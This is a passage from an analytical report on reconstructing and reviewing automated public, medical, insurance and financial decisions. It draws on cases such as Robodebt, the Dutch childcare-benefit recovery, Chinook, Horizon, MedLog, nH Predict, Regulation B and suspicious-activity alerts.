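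An official reassessing the student's debt properly would need her pay for each fortnight, the dates of her claim, the income she reported and the benefit rates in force. A debt covering two years involves 52 fortnightly calculations. In May 2020 the government instead announced that it would refund repayments on debts calculated wholly or partly from averaged income. To find those debts, officials needed to know which method the agency had used, which is much easier to establish than each person's fortnightly earnings. A decision record that names the method can therefore speed up a mass correction even if the underlying evidence is gone.

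A better record would probably not have ended the Robodebt scheme sooner, because people already knew how the calculation worked. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an official overview of the commission's report. The commission had a budget of about A$30 million.

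### The Dutch childcare-benefit recovery

For years, Dutch authorities wrongly stopped or reclaimed the childcare benefit of tens of thousands of parents, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to check. The government began a recovery operation in 2020, and an agency called UHT has since reassessed the cases of nearly 70,000 parents. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 people as victims.

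For each reassessment, staff collect documents from several systems. A full file contains the parent's own account, notes of conversations, decisions and evidence for each benefit year, letters, complaints, compensation calculations and any entries on fraud or monitoring lists. Staff then black out information about other people and check the result before releasing it. Files range from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand.

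Until a reform in late 2023, separate teams compiled overlapping files for the first assessment, for an objection and for a committee that advises on actual losses. A parent who went through all three needed three files. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Geannoteerde Agenda Voortgangsgesprek Stas HT met de Werkgroep Toeslagenadvocaten* (2026), a bundle of papers that the finance ministry released, includes staff estimates from August 2023 of the average hours involved:

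| File | Compiling | Blacking out and checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Objection | 8 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| Committee on actual losses | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| New single file | 5.3 | 10 | 15.3 |
| Each later addition to the single file | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the old arrangement, file work for a parent who used all three procedures took 40.5 hours. With the single file, two additions and a short overview of the facts that takes 2.4 hours, the total falls to 21.7 hours. The ministry expected to save 30–50% across all parents, but attributed much of that to its earlier decision to send most parents only the short overview. These estimates predate the reform, and the papers recommend checking them against practice.

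The table also leaves out two items that can take many hours. Preparing an overview of what a parent had paid and what the authorities had set off against other debts took another 9.4 hours on average. The timeline of each case came from an automatic export, which was at risk of being disabled in December 2023 by a planned move to new systems. Compiling the timeline by hand would have added about ten hours per file, far more than the 51 extra minutes that staff expected to spend on compiling the fuller single file.

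Waiting times were much longer than these hours suggest. In October 2023 the ministry expected parents who had asked for their complete personal file to wait about three years. It offered them the single file instead. When UHT contacted 2,376 of these parents, 1,207 said they no longer needed further information. Large backlogs kept the average turnaround at 91 days in 2025, but it fell to 45 days in early 2026.

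About 900 parents were waiting for files in mid-March 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the responsible minister. For some 320 of them, the file was complete except for the payment overview. Staff were producing about 90 of these overviews a week.

UHT's staff grew from 420 full-time equivalents in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025, then fell to 1,562 a year later. Few of them can have been compiling files. UHT expects to prepare about 3,000 files in 2026, which would occupy fewer than 50 people working 1,600 hours each, even if every file needed 15.3 hours plus a payment overview. Most of the other work is hearing parents, judging their cases, and calculating and paying compensation.

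Because of the delays, judges had ordered UHT 17,937 times by the end of 2025 to decide by a set date. UHT had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, almost four in five. It still had 8,703 objections open, and the advisory committee was taking 21 weeks on average. According to the 2023 papers, many parents objected mainly to obtain information, so slow access to files was causing some of the reviews, which also required those files.

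Quick checks did not remove the need for full ones. UHT first gave each parent a rapid test. It recognised 14,805 parents who failed that test as victims only after a full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims. It recognised only 92 more after objections.

### The log that nobody thought existed

Many disputes depended on whether a parent had received a letter asking for information. When the recovery began in 2020, officials believed the authorities had kept no central record of letters sent and replies received. That was true of cases that staff had handled individually, and officials assumed it was also true of mass mailings. UHT therefore decided that if a parent had lost benefit for not replying but said the letter had never arrived, it would accept the parent's account when it could not find a copy of the letter.

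In the summer of 2024, UHT received a specific report that a log of requests, reminders and replies did exist and that the benefits service still used it in daily work. Staff had earlier questioned whether so many letters could have gone missing, and one had pointed to information about letters sent in a certain period. Each time, managers had largely confirmed the existing policy. The government asked its internal auditors to examine the log and decided not to reopen past decisions, though officials may now use the log when they consider objections.

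Nobody knows how many parents the log would have affected, because UHT would have to reassess each case, and a parent whose letter did arrive may have been treated unfairly in another way. The policy was still reasonable, since the parents had not caused the evidence to be missing. The expensive mistake was to assume for four years that no log existed because nobody had found one. A reviewer can reduce that risk by asking the staff who run the daily process what they search when a claimant phones.

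### Chinook's deleted working notes

Canadian visa officers use Chinook, an Excel-based tool that the immigration department developed in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of temporary-residence applications. One module displays information from many applications in columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt. Officers can also write working notes, which the department's manual compares to a sticky note. Every day, the department deletes the material that Chinook generates.

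In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Federal Court considered how this affects a review. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business, applied to study management in Canada and bring her son. An officer doubted that Mehrara would go home afterwards and refused for that reason. The file recorded that the officer had used Chinook, but the court record contained no working notes or spreadsheet. Mehrara and her son argued that the court could not review the decision without the notes and spreadsheet.

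Justice Battista held that the record was complete for this case. Their main complaint was that the officer's reasons did not match the evidence, and he could judge that from the application and the reasons alone. He considered each missing item separately:

- The working notes were temporary thoughts that the final reasons replaced, and a court reviews the reasons.
- Chinook can display "risk indicators", warnings based on patterns in earlier applications, but the main file showed that none applied here.
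- The spreadsheet only rearranged information held in the main file, apart from the working notes.

He also kept the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence, and said the argument that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgment was speculative. Mehrara and her son still won, because the officer had not explained why travelling with a child would weaken Mehrara's ties to Iran when her husband was staying there, or why the study plan made no sense for someone with her background. The court sent both applications to a different officer.

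Canadian courts have set decisions aside because other documents were missing. The judge distinguished two cases from 2018 in which applicants had submitted relevant evidence that did not appear in the record, so nobody could be sure the decision-maker had seen it. That was a failure in the original decision, whereas the absence of Chinook's notes, in his view, could affect only the court's review.

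This distinction works when an applicant can win on the written reasons. It helps less when a refusal reads well because the officer adapted a sensible ready-made paragraph without studying the file. Working notes might reveal that, but an applicant can hardly show they are relevant without reading them. Applicants would ordinarily request production under Rule 17, but Mehrara and her son did not because no notes were left to produce. They relied partly on an affidavit from a lawyer who studies automation, which ran to 1,105 pages with exhibits but could not supply the notes.

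The judge warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that other cases could turn out differently, particularly if risk indicators were present. In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Daly attributes the result to the weak link between the missing material and the applicants' original pleadings. An applicant who suspects that the software mattered should therefore say so in the first court document and explain which error it may have caused.

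### What Canada's directive requires

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to federal systems that make or recommend administrative decisions. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment before using such a system. It must also document the system's decisions, explain them to the people affected, and provide a way to challenge them. The assessment form includes questions about an audit trail, such as whether it records the system's recommendations and shows who had authority to decide.

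Chinook shows how a system can remain outside these duties. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports the immigration department's view that Chinook is not a decision-making tool and that all its information is available in the official system. The directive would not apply on that view. The court also described Chinook as a way to manage information, but found that the working notes were not in the official system.

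Published assessments are therefore limited evidence of compliance. They show that a department completed the form for the systems it chose to declare. Someone would have to try to reconstruct a sample of decisions to find out whether the records are adequate.

### Horizon and the price of audit data

The UK Post Office used output from its Horizon accounting software as evidence in criminal trials. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, were contractually responsible for certain shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon recorded shortfalls, the Post Office demanded repayment from many sub-postmasters and prosecuted hundreds. Software faults may have caused some of the shortfalls.

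The supplier, Fujitsu, held an audit archive of what had happened at each branch. The Post Office had to request extracts from it, and its contract included a limited number of requests each year, with a charge for more. Prosecutors therefore had a financial reason to rely on the summary figures. Sub-postmasters could not search the archive. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, so defendants needed the archive's data to justify asking for it.

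In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. By then the people convicted had lost their businesses or reputations, and some had been to prison. The court found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. In many of these cases nobody appeared to have obtained the audit data before the conviction. The archive existed and the supplier could search it, so better record-keeping at the branches would not have solved the problem. A contract for such a system should give the organisation the extracts it needs for every disputed case at no extra charge, and require it to pass them to the person it accuses.

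### Whether automation saves more than review costs

Alshehri notes that public bodies adopt automation mainly to reduce costs and improve efficiency. There is a serious argument that it still saves money after the cost of reviews. Most people never challenge a decision, so a small saving on each decision can pay for a few long investigations. Human decisions also lead to appeals, and their files can be just as incomplete, so only the extra work that automation causes should count against it.

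The Dutch hours allow a rough estimate of when compiling files cancels out the time saved by automation. An objection file took 14.5 hours under the old arrangement, and the payment overview raised that to about 24. If automating a decision saves half an hour of an official's time, compiling one such file uses up the time saved on 48 decisions. The saving therefore disappears if slightly more than 2% of decisions need such a file that a manual process would not have required. Many systems would stay below that rate in an ordinary year. The Dutch files are also unusually complicated, since they cover several years and an official scandal.

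The calculation is unreliable when one error affects many people. A careless official may misjudge a few claims, but Robodebt applied the same faulty method throughout a national programme. Requests for review then arrive together, in greater numbers than the available staff can handle, and the resulting delays lead to further disputes. An average review rate from quiet years would not account for this surge.

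The Dutch operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expects to need no more than €11.6 billion in total. Only part of this is the cost of review. Much of it is compensation and debt relief, which the state owes because it harmed people and would still owe if its records had been perfect. The government has budgeted about €4.3 billion for 2026 onwards. Roughly a quarter of that, just over €1 billion, is for running the various schemes, which involves much more than finding out what happened. The figures also leave out whatever the earlier automation saved, so they don't establish that it made a net loss.

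Chinook is the best example in support of the argument. The court could review Mehrara's refusal from documents in the main file, so deleting the notes did not prevent a remedy. The department saved on storage and disclosure, but it also faced a long dispute over what the notes might have contained.

Any such comparison also has to include work done by people outside the agency. When an Australian benefit recipient spent a weekend looking for old payslips, or a sub-postmaster paid an accountant to examine a false shortfall, neither the time nor the fee appeared in the public body's accounts. If only officials' hours are counted, automation looks cheaper when the people affected have to do more of the reconstruction themselves.

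## Reviewing clinical alerts and coverage refusals

Healthcare reviews often begin in one of two ways. A patient gets worse on a ward where software should have given a warning, and the hospital wants to know what the software displayed and what staff did. Or an insurer uses software in deciding to refuse payment for care, and the patient wants the refusal reversed. The hospital already holds most of the evidence it needs, even if combining it is hard, while the patient has to get evidence from the insurer.

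### Finding out what the clinician saw

Suppose a patient in intensive care goes into circulatory failure at 05:00. A model has scored her risk every five minutes through the night, and the software alerts a doctor when the score passes a threshold. The reviewer needs to establish:

1. what score the model returned, and from which data;
2. whether the score produced an alarm;
3. whether the alarm reached anyone;
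4. whether that person looked at it;
5. what they did next.

If the score never passed the threshold, the model or its data may be at fault. The reviewer should check the staff rota instead if the alarm went to a doctor who had already gone home.

Reviewers usually start with the health record's *access log*, often called an audit log, which lists who opened or changed a patient's record and when. It might show that a nurse opened the chart at 02:14 and a doctor ordered a blood test at 02:31. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) note in *A global log for medical AI* that researchers have used these logs to study how clinicians work, but that the logs do not capture the use of AI models. The reviewer therefore has good evidence for the last step, some for the fourth and little for the first three. Opening a chart doesn't prove that the nurse noticed an alarm, and the log doesn't record bedside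 conversations.

### MedLog

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format with one record for each run of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields. The last column shows what they might contain for the invented patient.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event number, times, server, MedLog version | Event 7041, 02:10 |
| Model instance | Model, version and documentation | Circulatory model, version 3 |
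| User identity | The process that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | Scheduled job |
| Target identity | The patient or claim, if there is one | Patient's record number |
| Inputs | Data or prompts, or references for retrieving them | Blood pressure from 02:08, lactate from 20:30 |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Retrieved text, written reasoning, uncertainty, attributions | Contribution of each input |
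| Outputs | What the software produced for clinicians or patients | Risk 0.41, alarm |
| Outcomes | Later actions and results, where known | Lactate test ordered at 02:31 |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments | "Already reviewed" |

The software builds the record from successive messages. It sends the first when the model starts, which fills the first five fields and creates the event number. Later messages include that number and add the remaining fields. For the invented patient, the score would follow within moments, the blood test 21 minutes later and the doctor's comment perhaps the next morning. If the model crashes, the first message remains on record, so the reviewer can tell a failed calculation from one that never began. When an agent calls several models or tools, a shared run number links their records.

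Hospitals can keep compact records for routine monitoring or detailed traces, which add the internal artifacts, for cases that somebody may need to reconstruct. They can collect traces continuously, at random, after a model update or only when the risk seems high. The last option saves storage but is a poor choice for investigating missed warnings, because a patient whom the model wrongly rated as safe would have no detailed trace.

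MedLog doesn't cover everything a reviewer needs. The outputs field shows what the software produced for a clinician but not whether she read it, although a hospital can add access-log entries to the outcomes field. MedLog has no dedicated field for the alarm threshold or for who approved it, so it is closer to a well-structured event log than to a full decision record. It also doesn't record the use of chatbots on staff members' own phones.

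To protect privacy, a hospital can store references to clinical data instead of copies, but this works for a review only if the database keeps old values. Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping MedLog outside the legal medical record. A patient who requests her record might then not receive the log.

### The four deployments

Noori and colleagues used MedLog with four systems:

| Place | What the model did | Days | Patients | Records |
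|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of worsening tetanus, using a wearable pulse sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracted answers from patient notes for a sepsis quality report | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

Reviewers can investigate only what each site logged. In Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the model put the probability of severe tetanus above 50%. A reviewer could study false alarms but would find no record of a deterioration that the model missed. The alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patients, and 1,105 of the records include real-time annotations. The clinician dismissed or marked as uncertain five alerts that came in the six hours before one patient's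 tetanus reached its most severe grade.

The San Diego system asked a language model each question seven times and took the majority answer. MedLog kept all seven answers, which show how close each vote was. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that match, so if six answers agree and one differs, 15 of the 21 pairs match and agreement is 71%. Average agreement was 95.4%, but only 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. An auditor with little time could start with the questions on which the answers differed. Human reporting of such quality measures takes an estimated 785 hours per physician a year in the United States, but the deployment did not measure how much of that time MedLog would save.

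In New York, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. This error was visible only across multiple records, and the average results hid it because evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions.

### What the Bern records revealed

The University Hospital of Bern ran its warning model, BEACON, as part of a randomised trial. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The MedLog records confirmed this, with 16.5% of all alarms falling in the first hour after admission. At one record every five minutes, the average patient's records cover about 88 hours, so the first hour was only about 1% of the monitored time. Early alarms were also about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those whose organs later failed.

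Doctors are already paying close attention during that first hour, so the team stopped sending them alarms generated in it. The study doesn't report whether this improved care. The change complicates later reviews, because a record from the first hour may contain an alarm that no doctor received. BEACON also silences alarms for a period after each one, and lengthens that period for patients who remain at high risk. A reviewer who finds a high score therefore has to check the notification rules in force that day before blaming anyone for ignoring it.

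The records also showed that predicted risk was much lower when laboratory measurements were old, a problem staff could not see. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model was partly using a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor could mistake a falling score for a sign that the patient was improving. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect, but it had left out cases with missing measurements, where the problem is worst. In any incident involving a low score, the reviewer should therefore check the age of each input as well as its value.

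It is harder to establish why a clinician acted. Staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of comparison times. The alarm may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctor may have independently noticed the same decline that the model detected. Reviewers can't tell which from the records, so they still have to ask the doctor about an individual case.

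What an input measures can also change while its name stays the same. In mid-2023 Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, noticed that the results of one enzyme test had shifted, and traced the shift to a new test kit introduced in March. A reviewer comparing results from before and after the switch could mistake the new kit's effect for a change in the patient.

These are all benefits for monitoring. Noori and colleagues did not time individual reviews, so they do not estimate how many hours MedLog would save after an incident.

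### ClinGuard's record for clinical agents

Language-model agents could also arrange care, for example by sending a patient's papers to nursing homes. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a separate software layer that checks each action before an agent can carry it out. The layer approves the action, sends it back for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person, and writes a decision record.

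The record contains the patient data available at the time, the evidence consulted, the rules applied and their versions, the options rejected, the required sign-offs, and the action and its result. In one worked example, an agent proposes sending a referral without a compulsory screening form, and ClinGuard prompts it to attach the form first. The record also lists two nursing homes. Nobody has confirmed that the one closest to the patient's family can provide the care she needs, and the other can provide it but is outside her insurer's network. If the hospital had kept only the final referral, a relative who later asked why it passed over the nearer home would have to rely on someone's memory.

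Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the system could still delete the latest entries, or replace both the records and the software that checks them. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to regularly publish the latest hash to an outside party.

Nobody has yet used ClinGuard in live care. In bench tests with up to 32 users at once, its checks took about a tenth of a second in transactions that lasted around 25 seconds. The researchers also planted five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient data. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real hospital records. It did worst on missing documents in the synthetic set, at 56.5%, because every proposal already lacked a required document before the researchers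 altered it.

These rates do not predict how many natural errors ClinGuard would catch, because the researchers designed the faults around its checks. No proposal in the tests reached approval, so the record of a completed action remains untested. Three of the researchers have applied for a patent on the system. A planned trial at Duke University will measure delays in placing patients and the amount of repeated work, but those outcomes will not show how long an auditor needs to reconstruct a decision.

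### Appealing an insurer's refusal

In the United States, many treatments need *prior authorisation*, an insurer's approval before the patient receives them. The route for contesting a refusal depends on the type of insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's insurance mainly for older people, and follow these steps:

1. The patient or her doctor asks the plan to reconsider, and someone who took no part in the refusal decides.
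2. If the plan still refuses, it sends the case to an independent reviewer that works for Medicare.
3. If that fails, she can go to an administrative law judge, provided enough money is at stake, then to the Medicare Appeals Council and finally to a federal court.

Patients can get a faster review when a plan stops paying for care that has already begun, such as a nursing facility stay. The plan must give at least two days' notice, and the patient has until noon on the day before coverage ends to request an independent review. Federal rules require the plan to prove that ending coverage is correct. Missing evidence should therefore count against the plan, unlike under Robodebt, where it counted against the person with the alleged debt.

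Medicare Advantage refusal notices must state specific reasons. Since January 2026, a further federal rule has required these plans, among others, to give the doctor a specific reason for refusing prior authorisation for anything except a drug. A doctor can check a reason such as "the patient walked 50 metres unaided on 4 May" against the physiotherapist's notes, whereas "not medically necessary" gives her little to answer. Neither rule requires the insurer to disclose whether software was involved, and the clinical reason in the letter may have been written afterwards to justify a coverage end date that software chose.

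The patient therefore needs more than the letter. AI Health Pulse, a consultant's newsletter, describes a compliance team that knows a risk score contributed to a refusal but not which inputs produced the score or whether the model has changed since. In a nursing care case, the patient should ask for the length of stay the software predicted, the date of that prediction, the notes the deciding clinician had, and the clinician's name and qualifications. The insurer's records of other cases can show how often its staff departed from the software's prediction.

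### What appeal figures can show

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the insurers, reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million prior-authorisation requests in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, leaving about 2.8 million untested on appeal. The plans reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals, or roughly 310,000, which is just under a tenth of all refusals.

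The article also describes a federal investigation of refused stays in skilled-nursing facilities, in which about 95% of appealed refusals ended in approval. The figure was 97% for requests handled by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. These rates are alarming, but they are not error rates for all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when their case is strong. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, and the refusal may have been reasonable without it. A reconstruction can identify such refusals by establishing what the file contained on the day of the decision.

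The widely repeated claim that UnitedHealth's algorithm has a 90% error rate has the same weakness. It comes from a lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that means 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. An independent review of a few hundred randomly chosen refusals would give a far better estimate of the error rate than the appeals do.

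Figures on staff time are older and less direct. Wu and colleagues report that physicians spend about 14 hours a week on paperwork for prior authorisations and medication refills, citing a 2017 survey by the American Medical Association among other sources. This figure covers routine requests as well as disputes, so it cannot be used as the time an appeal takes. It also excludes the time the insurer spends and the time the patient's family spends finding documents.

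### What courts have ordered insurers to disclose

The 90% claim comes from *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that two families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families say that nH Predict, a naviHealth program, overrode doctors' judgment. The program estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with about six million others.

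According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth's target in 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the program, though a target for the average across many patients would have left them more.

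The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) decided on 9 March which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. As Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, the court allowed questions about the software because the plan's own materials said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The families therefore need to know who or what actually made them. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) gives these rulings on the seven categories they requested:

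| Documents requested | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Policies and procedures for care after hospital | Partly granted, including staff training on AI |
| Development and use of nH Predict | Granted |
| Purchase of the business and financial benefits of nH Predict | Refused |
| Investigations into the use of AI | Government investigations only |
| Staff incentives for using nH Predict | Refused |
| Oversight of AI | Granted |
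| Employees who issued notices ending coverage | Identities of certain employees only |

Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* instead counts six of the seven categories as at least partly granted. Either way, the families can examine how the program works and whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' judgment. If National Law Review is right about incentives, the families will find it harder to show how strongly managers pressed staff to follow the program.

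Most of these documents concern the system as a whole. They could show that nH Predict routinely set the end of coverage without showing that it did so for Lokken. To establish that, a reviewer would need Lokken's projection, the date someone saw it and the medical notes that person read.

The order does not decide whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. In May the court gave the company more time to produce the documents, then reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In the latest dispute, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

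Humana, which also used nH Predict, is defending a class action on nearly identical facts. A separate suit alleges that a Cigna system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna logs showing that speed would be strong evidence that no doctor read the individual files, even if nobody can reconstruct how the software selected the claims.

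## Reviewing credit refusals, suspicious-transaction alerts and automated trades

Financial firms face three different kinds of review. A refused borrower wants to know why the lender turned her down, and US lenders must give her specific reasons. An examiner asks why a bank closed an alert about a customer, but US banks do not have to write down why they decided against reporting one. A market regulator may have to work out what thousands of trading programs did in the same few minutes. US regulators have a detailed record of share and option trades, but it costs so much that brokers have twice gone to court over the bill.

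### From a score to the reasons for a refusal

Under US Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough, so the lender has to identify the factors that lowered the score.

Suppose a scorecard awards points for six factors and the pass mark is 218. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark.

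| Factor | Applicant | Average for narrow passes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payments | 15 | 48 | 33 |
| Card use | 22 | 41 | 19 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 29 | 9 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Income | 50 | 46 | None |
| Total | 149 | 220 | 71 |

The lender's software ranks the shortfalls, looks up the reason codes for the largest, and prints the matching phrases in the letter. Here it would probably print the first four reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer-finance regulator's official interpretation, sets no number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. To check the letter, a reviewer needs the applicant's points, the averages used that day and the table that turns factors into codes. An error in that table would produce a false reason even if the score was right.

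The interpretation also requires a lender to give reasons that describe factors it actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender must mention it in the letter. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" and leave her to guess that she hasn't lived at her address long enough.

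Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgment. When they refuse an applicant, the reasons they give must come from the stage she failed. If she passes the scorecard but a credit analyst refuses her because her income is irregular, the refusal letter must give the analyst's reasons, even if the scorecard also counted income. If her score falls in a middle band and the analyst then refuses her, the letter must give reasons from both stages. A reviewer can't apply this rule unless the record shows which stage led to the refusal.

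Lenders that use complex models still have to give reasons for a refusal, though the reasons are harder to work out. The CFPB said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The regulation includes sample forms that list common reasons, and proper use of these forms satisfies the duty, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. But the CFPB said in a second circular, in 2023, that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the list if the real one is different or more specific. A lender that cuts a customer's limit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". Even an accurate method can leave a choice of which reasons to give, since the main reasons for the score in the earlier worked example changed with the reference applicant.

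### The EU right to a human review

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers more than a list of factors. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Where a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain human intervention, which consists of three rights:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
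- a chance to express her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result. Unlike the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, these apply whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing, so a lender can't avoid them by having an analyst approve each score.

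In the review, the lender looks at the case again and may reach the same decision. The review requires more evidence than a US notice does. An employee who sees only four reason codes can repeat them to the consumer but can't tell whether a missed payment belongs to someone else. The employee needs the original inputs and their sources, and the authority to change the result.

### What the Apple Card inquiry could explain

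Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card it issued with Apple, in August 2019. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. An Apple co-founder then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

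The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes two kinds of reconstruction. To test the system as a whole, the department obtained underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. It used regression analysis to compare men and women with equivalent credit characteristics and found similar outcomes.

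When the department also asked about the individuals who had complained to it, the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. Couples who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The bank could give these answers months later because it still had the data. The department found the decisions consistent with the bank's credit policy and found no unlawful discrimination. However, the explanations came from the bank under investigation, so replaying a sample of the decisions would have been a stronger test.

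The report appeared 16 months after the first complaints, although the bank could probably have told these customers much earlier why their limits were low. US law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit but not for the size of a limit, and its policy made customers wait six months before appealing. Within days of the complaints, the bank dropped that policy. It also raised both women's limits to match their husbands', which resolved the two cases but did not establish whether the original limits were wrong.

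### Investigating a suspicious-transaction alert

Banks use software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering, and an analyst decides whether to send the authorities a *suspicious activity report*. US law forbids the bank from telling the customer about such a report, so the customer can hardly appeal. Examiners, auditors and the bank's own managers review these decisions.

Suppose a café owner pays in $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,600 on Wednesday and $9,300 on Friday. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a deposit to avoid that report, known as *structuring*, is illegal. The software raises an alert because all three deposits fall just below the limit. The analyst then needs to assemble:

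1. the rule that raised the alert, with its threshold and version;
2. the customer's transactions over several months, including those at other branches;
3. the customer file, which shows the type of business and its expected income;
4. earlier alerts on the customer and what the bank decided about them;
5. any outside evidence, such as till receipts or the owner's explanation.

If the café has deposited about $9,500 every two days for years, the deposits are probably ordinary. They look much more suspicious if the owner used to deposit $14,000 at a time and changed after a cashier mentioned the reporting form. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, confirmed in joint guidance with the banking regulators that amounts close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the rules, and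 the transactions must total at least $5,000.

The bank generally has 30 days to file a report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. The period starts when the bank first detects facts that may justify filing, which may be later than the alert. The record should therefore include the date the analyst found those facts, such as the change in the café's deposits.

The share of alerts that a bank does not report is only a rough measure of this software's false-alarm rate. If a bank reports 50 of 1,000 alerts, an analyst may have wrongly closed some of the other 950, and some of the 50 reports may concern innocent customers. As with insurers' refusals, rechecking a random sample of alerts would give a better estimate, but finding suspicious transactions that the software never flagged requires a separate sample. An average time per alert can also mislead, since a few long investigations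 take far more work than the many alerts an analyst closes at first sight.

### Deciding not to report

Under the same guidance, issued on 9 October 2025, banks need not document a decision not to file a report. FinCEN had encouraged such records since 2006. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes John Hurley, the Treasury under-secretary, acknowledging the industry's complaint that it had to keep "an increasingly onerous level of documentation" for these decisions. FinCEN wants banks to spend the time on cases more useful to the police.

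In the guidance, FinCEN also says that banks have no duty to carry out a separate review of a customer after each suspicious-activity report, and may rely on their ordinary monitoring if it is reasonably designed. People had come to assume this duty existed because FinCEN suggested in October 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. A reviewer looking for the rule behind a bank's repeated reviews may therefore find only the bank's own policy.

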